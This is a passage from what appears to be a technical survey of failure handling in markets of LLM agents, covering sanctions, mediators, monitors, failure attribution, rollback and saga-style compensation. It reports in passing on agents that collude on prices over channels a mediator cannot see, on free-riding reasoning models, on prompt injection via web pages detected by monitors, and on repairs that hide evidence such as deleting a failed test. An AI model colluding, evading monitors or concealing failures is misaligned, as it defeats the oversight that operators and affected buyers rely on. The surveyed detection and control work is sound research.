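This is good evidence that enforced rules can work better than instructions, but the setting was favourable. The software could observe the whole market, and companies could not return under new names. The penalties responded to the same kind of pattern that the score measured, so agents that colluded less visibly might have scored well. The notices, fines and opportunities to recover were applied together, so their separate effects are unknown. The models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the strongest current ones.

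Sanctions have worked less well when the agents themselves had to impose them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool and can then pay to punish each other. Among people, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by roughly twelve tokens. Among language models, it produced no gain at any size tested, because the models punished the wrong players. Retaliation does not explain this pattern, which was already present in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The wording of the sanction, which was tested with four different labels, does not explain it either.

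In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents with 20 tokens each chose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, members could spend tokens to reward or punish others. Punishing uses up the punisher's own tokens, while everyone benefits from better behaviour, so each agent has a reason to leave punishing to others. The study found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, became free-riders, defined as agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

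These games differ too much from the market experiment to compare directly. Still, they suggest that designers should use fixed code to detect and punish violations where they can, much as they should use it to reach agreement.

### What rules miss, and who controls them

A mediator can check only the messages that pass through it, so two suppliers' agents could evade it by fixing prices over another channel. Harm can also come from a series of messages that are each permitted, so the mediator has to keep a record of earlier ones. In Tallam's architecture, for example, an agent that has read confidential material may lose permission to send anything outside for the rest of the session.

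Intentions are even harder to verify. Bhatia and Neuman distinguish whether a purchase followed the rules from whether it was what the user wanted, two questions that people often treat as one. Software can establish whether the rules were followed, both before and after the purchase, but it can only estimate what the user wanted, since nobody can observe that directly. They therefore consider the name "Verifiable Intent" misleading. The standard verifies limits such as the amount and the merchant, but it carries the user's open-ended instructions without enforcing them. If the hospital's agent ordered 2,000 gowns in the wrong size from an approved supplier at an acceptable price, the order could satisfy every such limit.

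Blocking a message can also harm the person the block is meant to protect. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat for a tenant. The letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, and the tenant loses the deposit. A human handling the exchange could have negotiated or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. A rule that blocks an action should therefore specify what happens to the unfinished task.

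Mediators give power to whoever controls them. In Minsky and Ungureanu's design, the law can change a message in transit and even name a different sender. An operator that also sold gowns could write rules that disadvantage its rivals. A single mediator is also a single point of failure, and it may not cope with a large market. Paes and colleagues tested theirs with only ten agents, whereas SELIC, the system they modelled, had 4,900 participants. Several organisations could share the mediator's job through Byzantine agreement, though this would require more messages.

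Even an honest mediator needs a set of rules, and rule-makers may disagree. Fornara and Colombetti mention an auctioneer that breaks an auction house's rule because the rule conflicts with a country's trade regulations. Rule-makers may also disagree about changes to the rules. The mediator that Carvalho and colleagues describe can detect when an amendment refers to something that does not exist, but it cannot determine whether the amendment is fair or whether its author had the right to make it.

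Without a central authority, a supplier can look for the market with the most lenient rules. Buyers have some influence over this choice. Minsky and Ungureanu point out that nobody has to accept a law, but a service can refuse all messages not sent under it. Similarly, a hospital that buys enough gowns can deal only with suppliers that accept its rules, though a small clinic may have to accept the suppliers' rules.

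## Detecting failures and tracing them to their source

A market can punish a violation, replace a dead agent or resend a lost message only after somebody notices the failure. An observer cannot be certain that an agent has stopped altogether, even though this should be the easiest failure to detect.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

Monitors usually detect crashes through heartbeats, which are messages sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is still running. Servers in DARX, for example, send heartbeats to each other. A monitor can also poll an agent by periodically asking whether it is running. In both cases, the monitor suspects a crash if nothing arrives before a set timeout.

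The suspicion can be wrong because the internet behaves like an asynchronous network, one with no upper limit on how long a message may take. Suppose the hospital's agent declares a supplier dead after ten minutes of silence. The supplier's server may have crashed, or its heartbeats may be stuck in a congested network and arrive after eleven minutes. The agent sees the same ten minutes of silence in both cases, so it declares the supplier dead in both, and is wrong in the second. A longer timeout does not remove the problem, because the delay could be longer still.

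In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) described failure detectors that make mistakes in terms of two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that every working agent eventually suspects every crashed agent and continues to suspect it. Accuracy, in its strictest form, means that nobody suspects an agent before it crashes. A detector can be complete by suspecting everyone or accurate by suspecting nobody, but no detector can guarantee both properties in an asynchronous network. Chandra and Toueg showed that agents can still reach agreement with much less accuracy. If a majority of agents never crash, it is enough that, from some point on, there is one working agent that nobody suspects, because that agent can lead the others to a decision.

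A longer timeout causes fewer false suspicions but slows the detection of real crashes. Suppose a supplier's host sends a heartbeat every minute, or 1,440 a day. One in a hundred arrives more than 5 seconds late, and one in ten thousand more than 30 seconds late. If the hospital allows a delay of 5 seconds, it falsely suspects the supplier about 14 times a day and notices a real crash within about 65 seconds. If it allows 30 seconds, it falsely suspects the supplier about once a week and notices a crash within about 90 seconds. The extra 25 seconds do little harm in this example, but they matter more when a buyer has only two minutes to accept an offer.

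A monitor can also lengthen an agent's timeout each time a suspicion proves false. If delays have an upper limit, even an unknown one, the false suspicions eventually stop. In an open market they never stop entirely, because the monitor has to find a suitable timeout for each new agent.

A heartbeat shows that a language-model agent's process is running, but not that its work is advancing. The host can keep sending heartbeats while the model repeats the same useless step, and a model that works silently for twenty minutes may be making good progress on a hard problem. The interim reports that the Contract Net allows are better evidence of progress, though a dishonest supplier can invent those too.

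### Sentinels: watching commitments from outside

In Klein and Dellarocas's design, an agent that joins the market registers with a registrar, which assigns it a sentinel. All the agent's later messages pass through this sentinel. The sentinel uses these messages to model the commitments its agent has made and received, and looks for signs that someone has broken one.

For example, when the hospital sends an award to the gown supplier, the supplier's sentinel reports the new commitment to a contract notary, a shared record of who owes what to whom. It then polls the supplier until the work is done. If the supplier stops answering, the sentinel can consult the notary to find the sterilisation firm still waiting for the gowns. A separate reputation server records the breakdown in case the supplier returns.

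The sentinel can detect commitments and many breaches from the agents' messages, without access to their code or internal state, so the design suits agents built by strangers. The sentinel can do more as an agent supports more of a few simple instructions, such as "are you alive?" and "cancel task X". But buyers benefit even from bid filtering alone, which requires no cooperation from the agent.

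The notary also lets the monitoring service see more than any participant can. For example, a service that sees every award can detect resource poaching, which no single supplier can detect.

Sentinels can crash too. Klein and Dellarocas proposed having another sentinel monitor each one and registering these monitoring duties with the notary, so that a replacement could take them over. Their analysis, which they called preliminary, covers sentinels that crash but not dishonest ones, which could keep answering polls while hiding their agents' breaches. The registrar and the notary also need either an operator that everyone trusts, as a governance mediator does, or several organisations that run them through Byzantine agreement.

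### What sentinels restored in a double auction

In the auction experiment by Parsons and Klein, lost calls for bids shut some traders out of the market. Sentinels can detect such losses from the other messages that agents send and receive. If a trader receives price quotes but has received no call to start bidding, its sentinel can conclude that the auction is under way and the call was lost. The sentinel then arranges with the auctioneer's sentinel to have the call sent again. Similarly, if a trader keeps bidding after the auctioneer has sent word that it won, the auctioneer's sentinel can conclude that the announcement was lost.

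Parsons and Klein compared markets without errors, markets with unrepaired lost calls, and markets in which the sentinels repaired the lost calls. All the traders in a market used the same bidding strategy, chosen from five, and almost every result averages 200 runs. Recovery remained in doubt only for "zero-intelligence plus", a strategy in which a trader adjusts its profit margin as it observes the market. The repairs added no significant message traffic.

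In a second set of runs, bids and offers arrived corrupted. This did much less harm because every trader still took part, and the sentinels eliminated the loss by detecting corrupted messages with a parity check and requesting them again. These repairs did add messages. The check assumed that each sentinel runs on the same machine as its agent, so that all corruption happens between sentinels. In an open market, a supplier could tamper with a sentinel running on its own machine.

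### Finding wrong content

A parity check can detect that a message changed in transit, but not that it was false when sent. The most reliable way to test a claim is to compare it with its source, for example by looking up a steriliser's licence in the public register. Agents seldom do this unprompted, as the runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues showed, so the procedure has to require it.

Some results can't be checked against an outside source but can be recomputed. Parsons and Klein built a sentinel that records all incoming bids and offers, works out the correct trades and prices itself, and replaces the auctioneer's announcement if the two differ. They did not report testing this function. Recomputing a result requires a fixed rule and access to all the inputs, so the hospital can recompute an invoice total but not a supplier's estimate of how long the sewing will take.

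Where neither method works, a monitor can look for behaviour that differs from the normal pattern. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to compress and reconstruct the logs of healthy runs. The networks tend to reconstruct logs from faulty runs badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. One network used measurements such as running time and the number of tool calls, another used the text the models produced, and a third combined the two. As an alternative, they used GPT-4o as a judge, instructing it to look for failures in each agent's input and output. The monitored agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and both language models are well behind current ones.

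| Failure | Combined detector: caught | Combined detector: false alarms | Model as judge: caught | Model as judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False entries in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

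Neither method was better in every case. The web-page attack made agents loop, which was clear from their running times, while the judge flagged nearly every run, healthy or not. Biased answers took no longer to produce than fair ones, so the judge, which could read the answers, did better. On the false database entries, the combined detector flagged healthy runs slightly more often than faulty ones, while the network that used only text did better, catching 71% of faulty runs with 28% false alarms.

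The combined detector took about 0.06 seconds per decision, compared with more than 8 seconds for the fastest methods that called a language model. But it needs many logs from healthy runs of the same application, over 2,000 in these tests, and must be retrained after changes such as a new tool. It also needs the agents' internal logs. The hospital could use it on its own team of agents, but for a supplier's agent, the hospital would have only the content and timing of the messages it receives.

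### Why most alarms can be false

Half the logs in that test were faulty. In a working market, faults are much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1% of messages are faulty, and a detector catches 90% of them while raising false alarms on 5% of sound messages. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are sound:

Real alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

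Share of alarms that are real: 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

Roughly six out of seven alarms are therefore false, even though the detector classifies about 95% of all messages correctly. Solomon and colleagues' combined detector caught 77% of failures on average and wrongly flagged 27% of healthy runs. If only 1% of runs were faulty, about 3% of its alarms would be real. They also had a language model review each alarm, which removed about 60% of the false ones. Even if this review never dismissed a real failure, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to about 7%.

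A second check helps much more if it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the first. If another detector with the same 90% and 5% rates examined the 585 flagged messages independently, it would flag 81 real faults and about 25 false alarms, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 faulty messages, compared with 10 for the first check alone. The improvement would be smaller if the two detectors made the same errors, as models that vote often do.

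The market's response to an alarm should depend on this share. An 85% chance of wasted effort is acceptable if the response is to look up a licence number. Before fining or expelling a supplier, the market needs further evidence, because otherwise most of the suppliers it punishes will be innocent.

### Which agent, and at which step?

Once a failure is confirmed, failure attribution identifies the agent and the step that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines this task and introduces a benchmark for it, Who&When. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

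The definition assumes a standard for what each agent should have done. In the gown example, the supplier's agent wrote the due date as 02/03 and the steriliser's agent read it as 3 February. Correcting either step would have saved the order. If writing an ambiguous date counts as a mistake, the supplier's agent is responsible because it acted first; otherwise, the steriliser's agent is responsible.

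Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 systems, most of them teams that software assembled for one question each. The other failures came from Magentic-One, a team designed by people. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own first judgements, so the labels the benchmark uses to score methods are partly a matter of opinion.

Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the logs in different ways. Giving it the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but on average did worse than random guessing at finding the step. Going through the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, with 14.2% accuracy. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy on the step was close to 0%. However, errors partly cancelled out over many failures. All the methods correctly identified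 which member of the Magentic-One team made decisive mistakes most often, which may be enough for an owner deciding what to improve.

The results have since improved a great deal. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, tested eight methods on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and its successor, Who&When Pro, without giving them the correct answers to the tasks. Their own method averaged 66.8% for the agent and 57.6% for the step across five sets of runs. It works in three stages:

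1. For each step, a model estimates which earlier steps it relied on.
2. The model examines the most likely of these handoffs and judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.
3. The model reads the whole log together with these findings and chooses the decisive step. It can choose any step, including one that raised no suspicion earlier.

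In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and other agents carried the mistake into the final answer. Because the mistake passed through several agents, only comparing each agent's source with its output shows where it began.

The method's accuracy varied widely around this average. It found the faulty step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs where researchers had planted a fault. On the natural failures in Who&When, it found the step in 54.0% of runs by the automatically assembled teams and 31.0% of runs by the hand-designed one. Planted faults can also leave accidental clues. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, a log field revealed the altered step, and Guo and colleagues had to remove that field before testing.

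Most of the progress since 2025 seems to come from the model that does the judging. Guo and colleagues used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. When they simply showed it the whole log, it found the step in 24.1% of the hand-designed team's failures and 50.0% of the others. GPT-4o had found it in 3.5% and 13.5% with the same setup. The full method added 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points to Jev's figures, with the handoff checks accounting for 3.4 and 2.4 of those points.

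*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports higher accuracy for identifying the agent, at 72.3%, and 50.0% for the step. Its method filters out irrelevant parts of the log before attribution. The comparisons differ, so these numbers do not establish which method is better. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) used a small model and found that many of its predictions for the hand-designed team's logs were more than 30 steps from the true step.

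Qi and colleagues criticise most attribution methods for assuming that each failure has one cause. Incidents in the market often have more than one, such as a server crash combined with a badly chosen timeout rule. A method that must name one agent and one step will miss the other causes and leave part of the problem unfixed.

### What the communication graph adds

A log records what agents wrote, but it may not show who was supposed to receive, use or check it. A communication graph, which shows which agents pass information to which others, supplies some of this context. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the graph helps in recognising which of the 14 MAST failure modes had occurred. It did not cover identifying the responsible agent or step.

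They distinguished four shapes: a pipeline, a hub with workers, a network of equals, and a shared pool of messages. Each had its own typical failures. In pipelines, for instance, agents withheld or ignored information unusually often, because a fact that one stage drops never reaches the next. The judging model received the system's shape, how often each failure mode had occurred in systems of that shape, and a short description of typical problems.

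On 851 traces, this raised the macro-F1 score of a small model, GPT-mini, from 0.173 to 0.350. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures found with the share of reports that were correct, weighting each failure mode equally. The stronger GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because it could already infer much of the structure from the log.

The gain for the small model may overstate what the graph contributes. Each framework in these traces had only one shape, so the shape also revealed the framework and the failures common in it. In a separate collection with planted faults and other frameworks, the small model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321 and the stronger one from 0.320 to 0.356.

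Studies of attribution also suggest that structure alone is not enough. When Guo and colleagues gave their model only a list of which steps relied on which others, accuracy rose slightly on three sets of runs and fell slightly on a fourth. Accuracy improved on all four when the model also had the findings about how agents had used their sources. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that graph-based methods identified the responsible agent less accurately on some longer runs, possibly because they miss failures that do not fit the assumed structure.

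In an open market, the graph is incomplete. The hospital knows it deals with the gown supplier but may not know that a sterilisation firm exists.

### Which records can establish a violation

Attribution starts from a failed task, but a system can also break its own rules and still complete the task. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) asked what evidence justifies claiming that a particular "collective mechanism" failed. A collective mechanism is one of the rules by which agents pass on, accept, store and act on shared information.

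In one run, agents had to choose between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports supported BETA with a weight of 2 each. Two others supported DELTA with a weight of 3 each, but both were copies of one news story, and the rules said to count copies once. BETA should have won by 4 to 3, but the step that admits evidence counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by 6 to 4. The agent that made the final decision noticed the duplication and still answered BETA. The error showed only in the admission step's own log, because the public transcript looked no different from that of a run in which the step had worked.

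Han therefore specifies for each mechanism both what counts as a violation and which records can settle the matter.

| Mechanism | A violation in the gown market | Records that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | A bid that the hospital needs never reaches its purchasing agent | The bid as sent, and the input the agent actually received |
| Admission | The hospital counts two copies of one review of a supplier as independent | The decision to accept each review, and where each came from |
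| State | A cancelled order stays in the shared order book | The book before and after the update |
| Action | The hospital chooses the right supplier but sends an award that the system rejects | The award as submitted, and the receipt |

The verdict on a possible violation is "supported" if every course of events that fits the records includes the violation, "ruled out" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. A missing record does not show that an event didn't happen, so deleting records can only add to the courses of events that fit. Deletion can therefore change "supported" or "ruled out" to "unknown", but it can never change one of them to the other.

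To test this, Han froze runs just before a mechanism acted and continued each one three ways: unchanged, with the mechanism broken, and with it restored. In 43 of 72 runs with a broken admission step, the final answer was still correct, so anyone who investigated only failed tasks would have missed those faults. Across all four types of mechanism, a language model identified 26% of the broken ones when it saw only the agents' public outputs and 63% when given internal records.

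Having more records did not stop the model from giving verdicts they didn't support. When Han deleted the decisive records, so that the right verdict was "unknown", a model with a general prompt still gave a firm verdict in 576 of 768 cases. Prompts that stated the rules of evidence reduced this to 53 of 533 cases, and adding worked examples reduced it to 8 of 435. Many answers with these prompts were missing or invalid, so the true rates may be higher. The improvement carried over only partly to a system built by other developers. There, the model correctly answered "unknown" when the decisive record was missing, but it kept its verdict in only 13 of 28 cases when irrelevant records were deleted.

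Existing logs rarely meet the standard. Han examined 156 published traces from a collection made for failure attribution and found none with enough evidence to show a violation of any of the four mechanisms. For 147 of them, every verdict was "unknown", and the other nine had only enough evidence to rule out one narrow kind of routing failure.

### What separate owners cannot detect

In those tests, one researcher could open every record, but in an open market the records needed to trace a failure often belong to several companies. Suppose the gown supplier notices the ambiguous date and sends the steriliser a correction, but the gowns still come back late. The supplier may have sent the correction to the wrong address, the network may have lost it, the steriliser's software may have dropped it from the conversation history, or the steriliser's agent may have read it and done nothing. The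 supplier has a record of what it sent, only the steriliser has a record of what its agent received, and the hospital has neither. The hospital therefore cannot determine the cause of the delay, even with a better model reading the same messages.

The most direct way to test whether a mistake was decisive is to correct that step and run the task again. Separate ownership also prevents this test, because the hospital cannot restart another owner's agent from the middle of an old order.

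Owners who do share their logs have a stake in the verdict. A steriliser that expects blame benefits from losing the one log that proves its fault, because the verdict then changes from "supported" to "unknown". It benefits more from editing the log, because the rule that deleting records cannot reverse a verdict holds only if the remaining records are genuine.

A market can limit this by requiring records in the contract. Each agent could sign a receipt for every message it accepts and regularly send the notary a digest of its log. If an agent later edited its log, the log would no longer match the digest, and a missing receipt or log would be a breach that an outsider can see. These records would not prove what originally went wrong, and a digest cannot show that a log was true when the agent wrote it.

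Some violations leave no trace that an outsider could request. Two suppliers that fix prices over a private channel may submit the same bids as two suppliers with equal costs. A steriliser that skips a safety test on a batch that happens to be sterile delivers what it promised, so nobody has a reason to ask for its records.

The hospital can still establish what the supplier signed, when the deadline passed and what arrived. That is enough to hold the supplier to its contract, even if the hospital doesn't know about the steriliser. The supplier can do the same with its subcontractor, so the companies can trace a failure one contract at a time, as long as each has kept records of its own dealings.

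## Recovery: reassigning, rolling back and compensating

Tracing a failure through several companies can take longer than the hospital can wait for its gowns, so recovery often has to begin before anyone knows the cause. An agent can hand the task to someone else, return to an earlier state and try again, or take new actions that offset what has already happened.

### Replacing a dead agent

Suppose the gown supplier's server fails permanently soon after the award. With timeout and retry, the hospital's agent loses the whole period up to the promised date. The supplier also stays in the matchmaker's directory, and its sterilisation slot stays reserved.

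Klein and Dellarocas proposed a coordinated repair instead, run by the sentinels that monitor each agent. When the supplier stops answering polls, the repair has three parts:

1. The matchmaker removes the supplier from its directory, so other buyers stop contacting it.
2. The sentinels announce the supplier's task again on the hospital's behalf.
3. They look for subtasks that the supplier had handed out. If the new supplier can use the sterilisation slot, it takes over that contract. Otherwise the sentinels cancel it, and the sterilisation firm can accept other work.

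Much of the benefit comes from starting early. Suppose the steriliser's agent fails an hour after accepting a 48-hour job. A supplier that relies on a timeout detects the failure at hour 48, and the replacement finishes at hour 96. If a sentinel polls every minute, the replacement can start soon after hour 1 and finish at about hour 49. If the supplier's own deadline was hour 60, waiting for the timeout also makes the supplier late. The hospital's timeout then expires too, which starts the chain of repeated announcements that Dellarocas and Klein called unzippering.

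Klein, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Dellarocas (2003) compared coordinated repair with timeout and retry in *Using Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services to Enable Robust Open Multi-Agent Systems*. They simulated a Contract Net in which contractors subcontracted parts of their tasks and some agents died. Coordinated repair completed tasks faster. The gain is likely to be smaller where there are fewer levels of subcontracting, as in a market where most suppliers do all the work themselves, because fewer timeouts can then trigger others.

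Reassignment can also do harm if the supplier presumed to have failed was only slow, because the hospital may end up with two suppliers sewing the same gowns and two invoices. Even if the hospital sends a cancellation first, it cannot tell whether a silent agent received it. A safer contract would make the award lapse if the supplier misses a progress report. Both sides would then know when the hospital is free to hire someone else, as long as their clocks roughly agree.

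### Checkpoints and how often to save them

A new supplier has to start from the beginning. An agent that can restart may avoid this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of its state. Passive replication uses the same idea for its backups, but a checkpoint is useful even without a standby machine.

Frequent checkpoints take time, while infrequent ones leave more work to repeat. Let C be the time needed to save a checkpoint, T the working time between checkpoints, and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up about C / T of the agent's time. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys about T / 2 of work once every M. The total share of time lost is roughly:

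C / T + T / (2M)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives Young's approximation, published in 1974:

T = √(2 × C × M)

If a checkpoint takes 2 minutes and failures come every 100 minutes on average, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 2 × 100) = 20 minutes. The agent then loses about 10% of its time to saving and 10% to repeating lost work. Saving every 10 or every 40 minutes would raise the total loss from 20% to 25%, so a rough estimate of the average time between failures is good enough. The formula assumes that saving takes much less time than this average.

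The state of a language-model agent is mostly text, which is very quick to save. If a save takes a tenth of a second, the same failure rate gives a checkpoint interval of about 35 seconds, or roughly one checkpoint per step, which is easily practical. Handling finished steps when the agent resumes is harder.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested this in five widely used agent frameworks and found that no two behaved alike. CrewAI reran completed steps after restoring a checkpoint, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph did not repeat a finished step when a workflow resumed after pausing for a person, but did repeat it after Khan killed the process. A third, pydantic-graph, could not resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step. The tests used fixed code in place of language models, so the frameworks caused these faults.

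Khan found another problem when several processes resumed the same paused workflow at once. Each could carry out the step awaiting approval, so approving one payment could release several. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the step. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before doing anything else. One process succeeds and the others have to stop.

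### The domino effect

Rolling back one agent can make its state inconsistent with the states of agents it has exchanged messages with. This can happen, for example, if the supplier and the steriliser save checkpoints independently.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:30 | The supplier saves a checkpoint |
| 09:40 | The steriliser saves a checkpoint |
| 09:50 | The steriliser sends the supplier a price |
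| 10:00 | The supplier saves a checkpoint |
| 10:10 | The supplier sends the steriliser an order |
| 10:20 | The supplier crashes and returns to its 10:00 checkpoint |

The steriliser now holds an order that the supplier has no record of sending. To make their records match, the steriliser would have to go back to 09:40. But the supplier's 10:00 checkpoint contains a price that the steriliser sent after 09:40, so the supplier has to return to 09:30. Messages from before then may push both of them back further. In the worst case, this domino effect returns every agent to the start.

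The operator of a closed system can prevent it by having all agents save checkpoints that are consistent with one another. In an open market, the steriliser has no reason to discard its morning's work because another company's server crashed. The supplier can protect itself by logging each message it receives and each one it is about to send. After a crash, it replays the log to restore a state that includes the order it placed, so the steriliser does not have to change anything.

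Even when all the records match, rollback can be wrong if someone has already acted on the discarded work. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that proposes meeting times, sends out invitations, and then discovers that the calendar data was out of date. The software can restore the first step and run it again, but the invitations still refer to the old time, which may not be in the new list of proposed times.

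DART therefore allows a local rollback only if it can identify the one subtask that failed, no completed later step depends on that subtask's output, and the rollback would not go back past an effect that its rules treat as irreversible. If no checkpoint meets these conditions, DART runs the whole task again. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it recovered correctly in every case where later work was already committed, while simply restoring the start of the failed subtask did not. People had to specify the possible restore points and the rules for effects in advance. DART also responds only to failures that the software reports, so it would not detect the out-of-date calendar by itself. Running the whole task again cannot recall an invitation that somebody has already read.

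Another approach is to cancel everything that depends on the discarded work. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested software that tracks which agents' work depends on which plan. In 120 sessions a supervising agent withdrew its plan, and each time the software prevented work based on that plan from surviving, a failure that occurred without the software. Databases have long used such cascading cancellations, but the method requires every effect to be reversible. Khan points out that this is no longer true once an agent has sent an email or made a payment.

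### Sagas: pairing each step with a remedy

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for long database transactions. A saga divides a task into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, that take effect one at a time. Each step has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ, which offsets its effect. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

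Suppose the hospital's agent orders 2,000 gowns at €4.10 each, with a 10% deposit, and the fourth step fails because no courier is free.

| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the gowns | Cancel the reservation | A €50 cancellation fee |
| 2. Pay the €820 deposit | Request a refund | A few days without the money |
| 3. Email surgeons that the gowns will arrive on 4 March | Email a correction | Operations that surgeons have already scheduled |
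| 4. Book a courier | None, because the step failed | |

The agent sends the correction, requests the refund and then cancels the reservation. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the reservation first, the supplier might be entitled to keep the deposit under its terms.

The last column shows that compensation, unlike rollback, leaves some effects in place. The hospital has paid €50, and people outside the saga saw each step as it happened. While the gowns were reserved, the supplier may have turned away another hospital that needed them, and nothing in this saga compensates that hospital.

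The email causes the most trouble, and the agent could have avoided sending it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts effects by whether the system can reverse them and whether it can postpone them. Reversible actions, such as reservations, run immediately with a compensation ready. The system holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the other steps have succeeded. It tells the agent that the email is queued, and the agent continues working. If the courier booking fails, the system deletes the email unsent.

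In tests on simulated retail customer service, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving stray effects, compared with at most 7% for most of the alternatives, including ordinary saga compensation. Atomix helped most when a tool had acted but its reply never arrived. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, so the clearer advantage of Atomix was in controlling irreversible actions. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have been sent and released all 500 that should have been.

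Delaying an action works only if later steps can proceed without its result. The hospital cannot delay an email asking a surgeon to choose a gown size if the order depends on the answer. A task may also contain two irreversible actions, and the second can fail after the system has released the first. Atomix reports this to the operator but cannot prevent it. Atomix also relies on programmers to label each tool correctly, and an email tool labelled as reversible would send emails immediately.

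### How much of the recovery to leave to a model

Saga designers traditionally wrote every step and compensation in advance. A language-model agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the path it takes may have no prewritten compensation. Several recent systems divide the work between the model and fixed code in different ways.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) has a model draw up a plan, attaches a compensation to each step, and keeps a permanent log outside the model. In its travel example, if the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and the train. Separate agents with short instructions check the plan against its constraints.

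The log matters because an agent that loses track of what has happened cannot know what to undo. In one of Chang and Geng's experiments, several friends had to reach a wedding, and an accident at 1:00 pm tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded with a schedule in which a driver set off for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems of this kind and described the resulting schedules, but they reported no success rates over repeated runs and did not test whether compensations worked on real or simulated bookings.

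*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses code for more of the recovery. RAC records every tool call. After a failure, it retries if the problem looks temporary, then asks a model for another way to do the step. If that fails, code reverses all the recorded actions, starting with those that depend on others. RAC then tells the agent what it has undone, so the agent does not have to infer it. A developer can name the compensation for each tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, a model has to find the compensation, along with details such as the booking reference.

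On customer-service tasks whose instructions described the possible failures, RAC and SagaLLM did about equally well. Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each three times.

| System | Successful runs out of nine |
|---|---|
| RAC | 8 |
| SagaLLM, modified | 4 |
| LangGraph agent with instructions on how to recover | 3 |
| LangGraph agent without them | 0 |

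The comparison with SagaLLM is uncertain because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code, which did not run. The repaired version sometimes got stuck replanning. Without a spending limit, it made ten new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations on one task before giving up. In the hardest task, the agent had to cancel two flight bookings after a third failed. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none with the stronger GPT-5.4, though three runs are too few to compare the models.

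If RAC cannot find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no lasting effects. This default is reasonable for a tool that prints text on a screen, but it is dangerous for an email tool, which has no "unsend" counterpart. RAC could report a complete rollback while the surgeons still expect their gowns.

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) lets a model propose any action or repair, but nothing takes effect until fixed code has checked it against a set of rules. One rule rejects a compensation that would leave other work without something it needs. For example, the hospital's agent could not cancel the gown order while a courier booking for the same gowns was still active. Another rejects repairs that merely hide the evidence of a problem, such as deleting a failed test. If a second failure occurs during a repair, the system abandons that repair and prepares a new one that accounts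 for both failures.

Chang and Geng asked four models how to respond to disruptions in the middle of a task. Mnemosyne's checks rejected 16 of the 40 proposals, and no proposal that broke the rules took effect. Chang and Geng also gave four cases to Temporal, a widely used system for running long workflows. With conventional safeguards, Temporal accepted one valid repair and three harmful ones. With Mnemosyne's checks added, it accepted only the valid repair.

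These results show that the checks work on the hazards their designers had in mind, but not that the rules are complete. A harmful repair that breaks no rule will pass. The checks also apply the rules to the system's records, so a false report that the gowns have arrived could lead to a repair that follows every rule but is useless.

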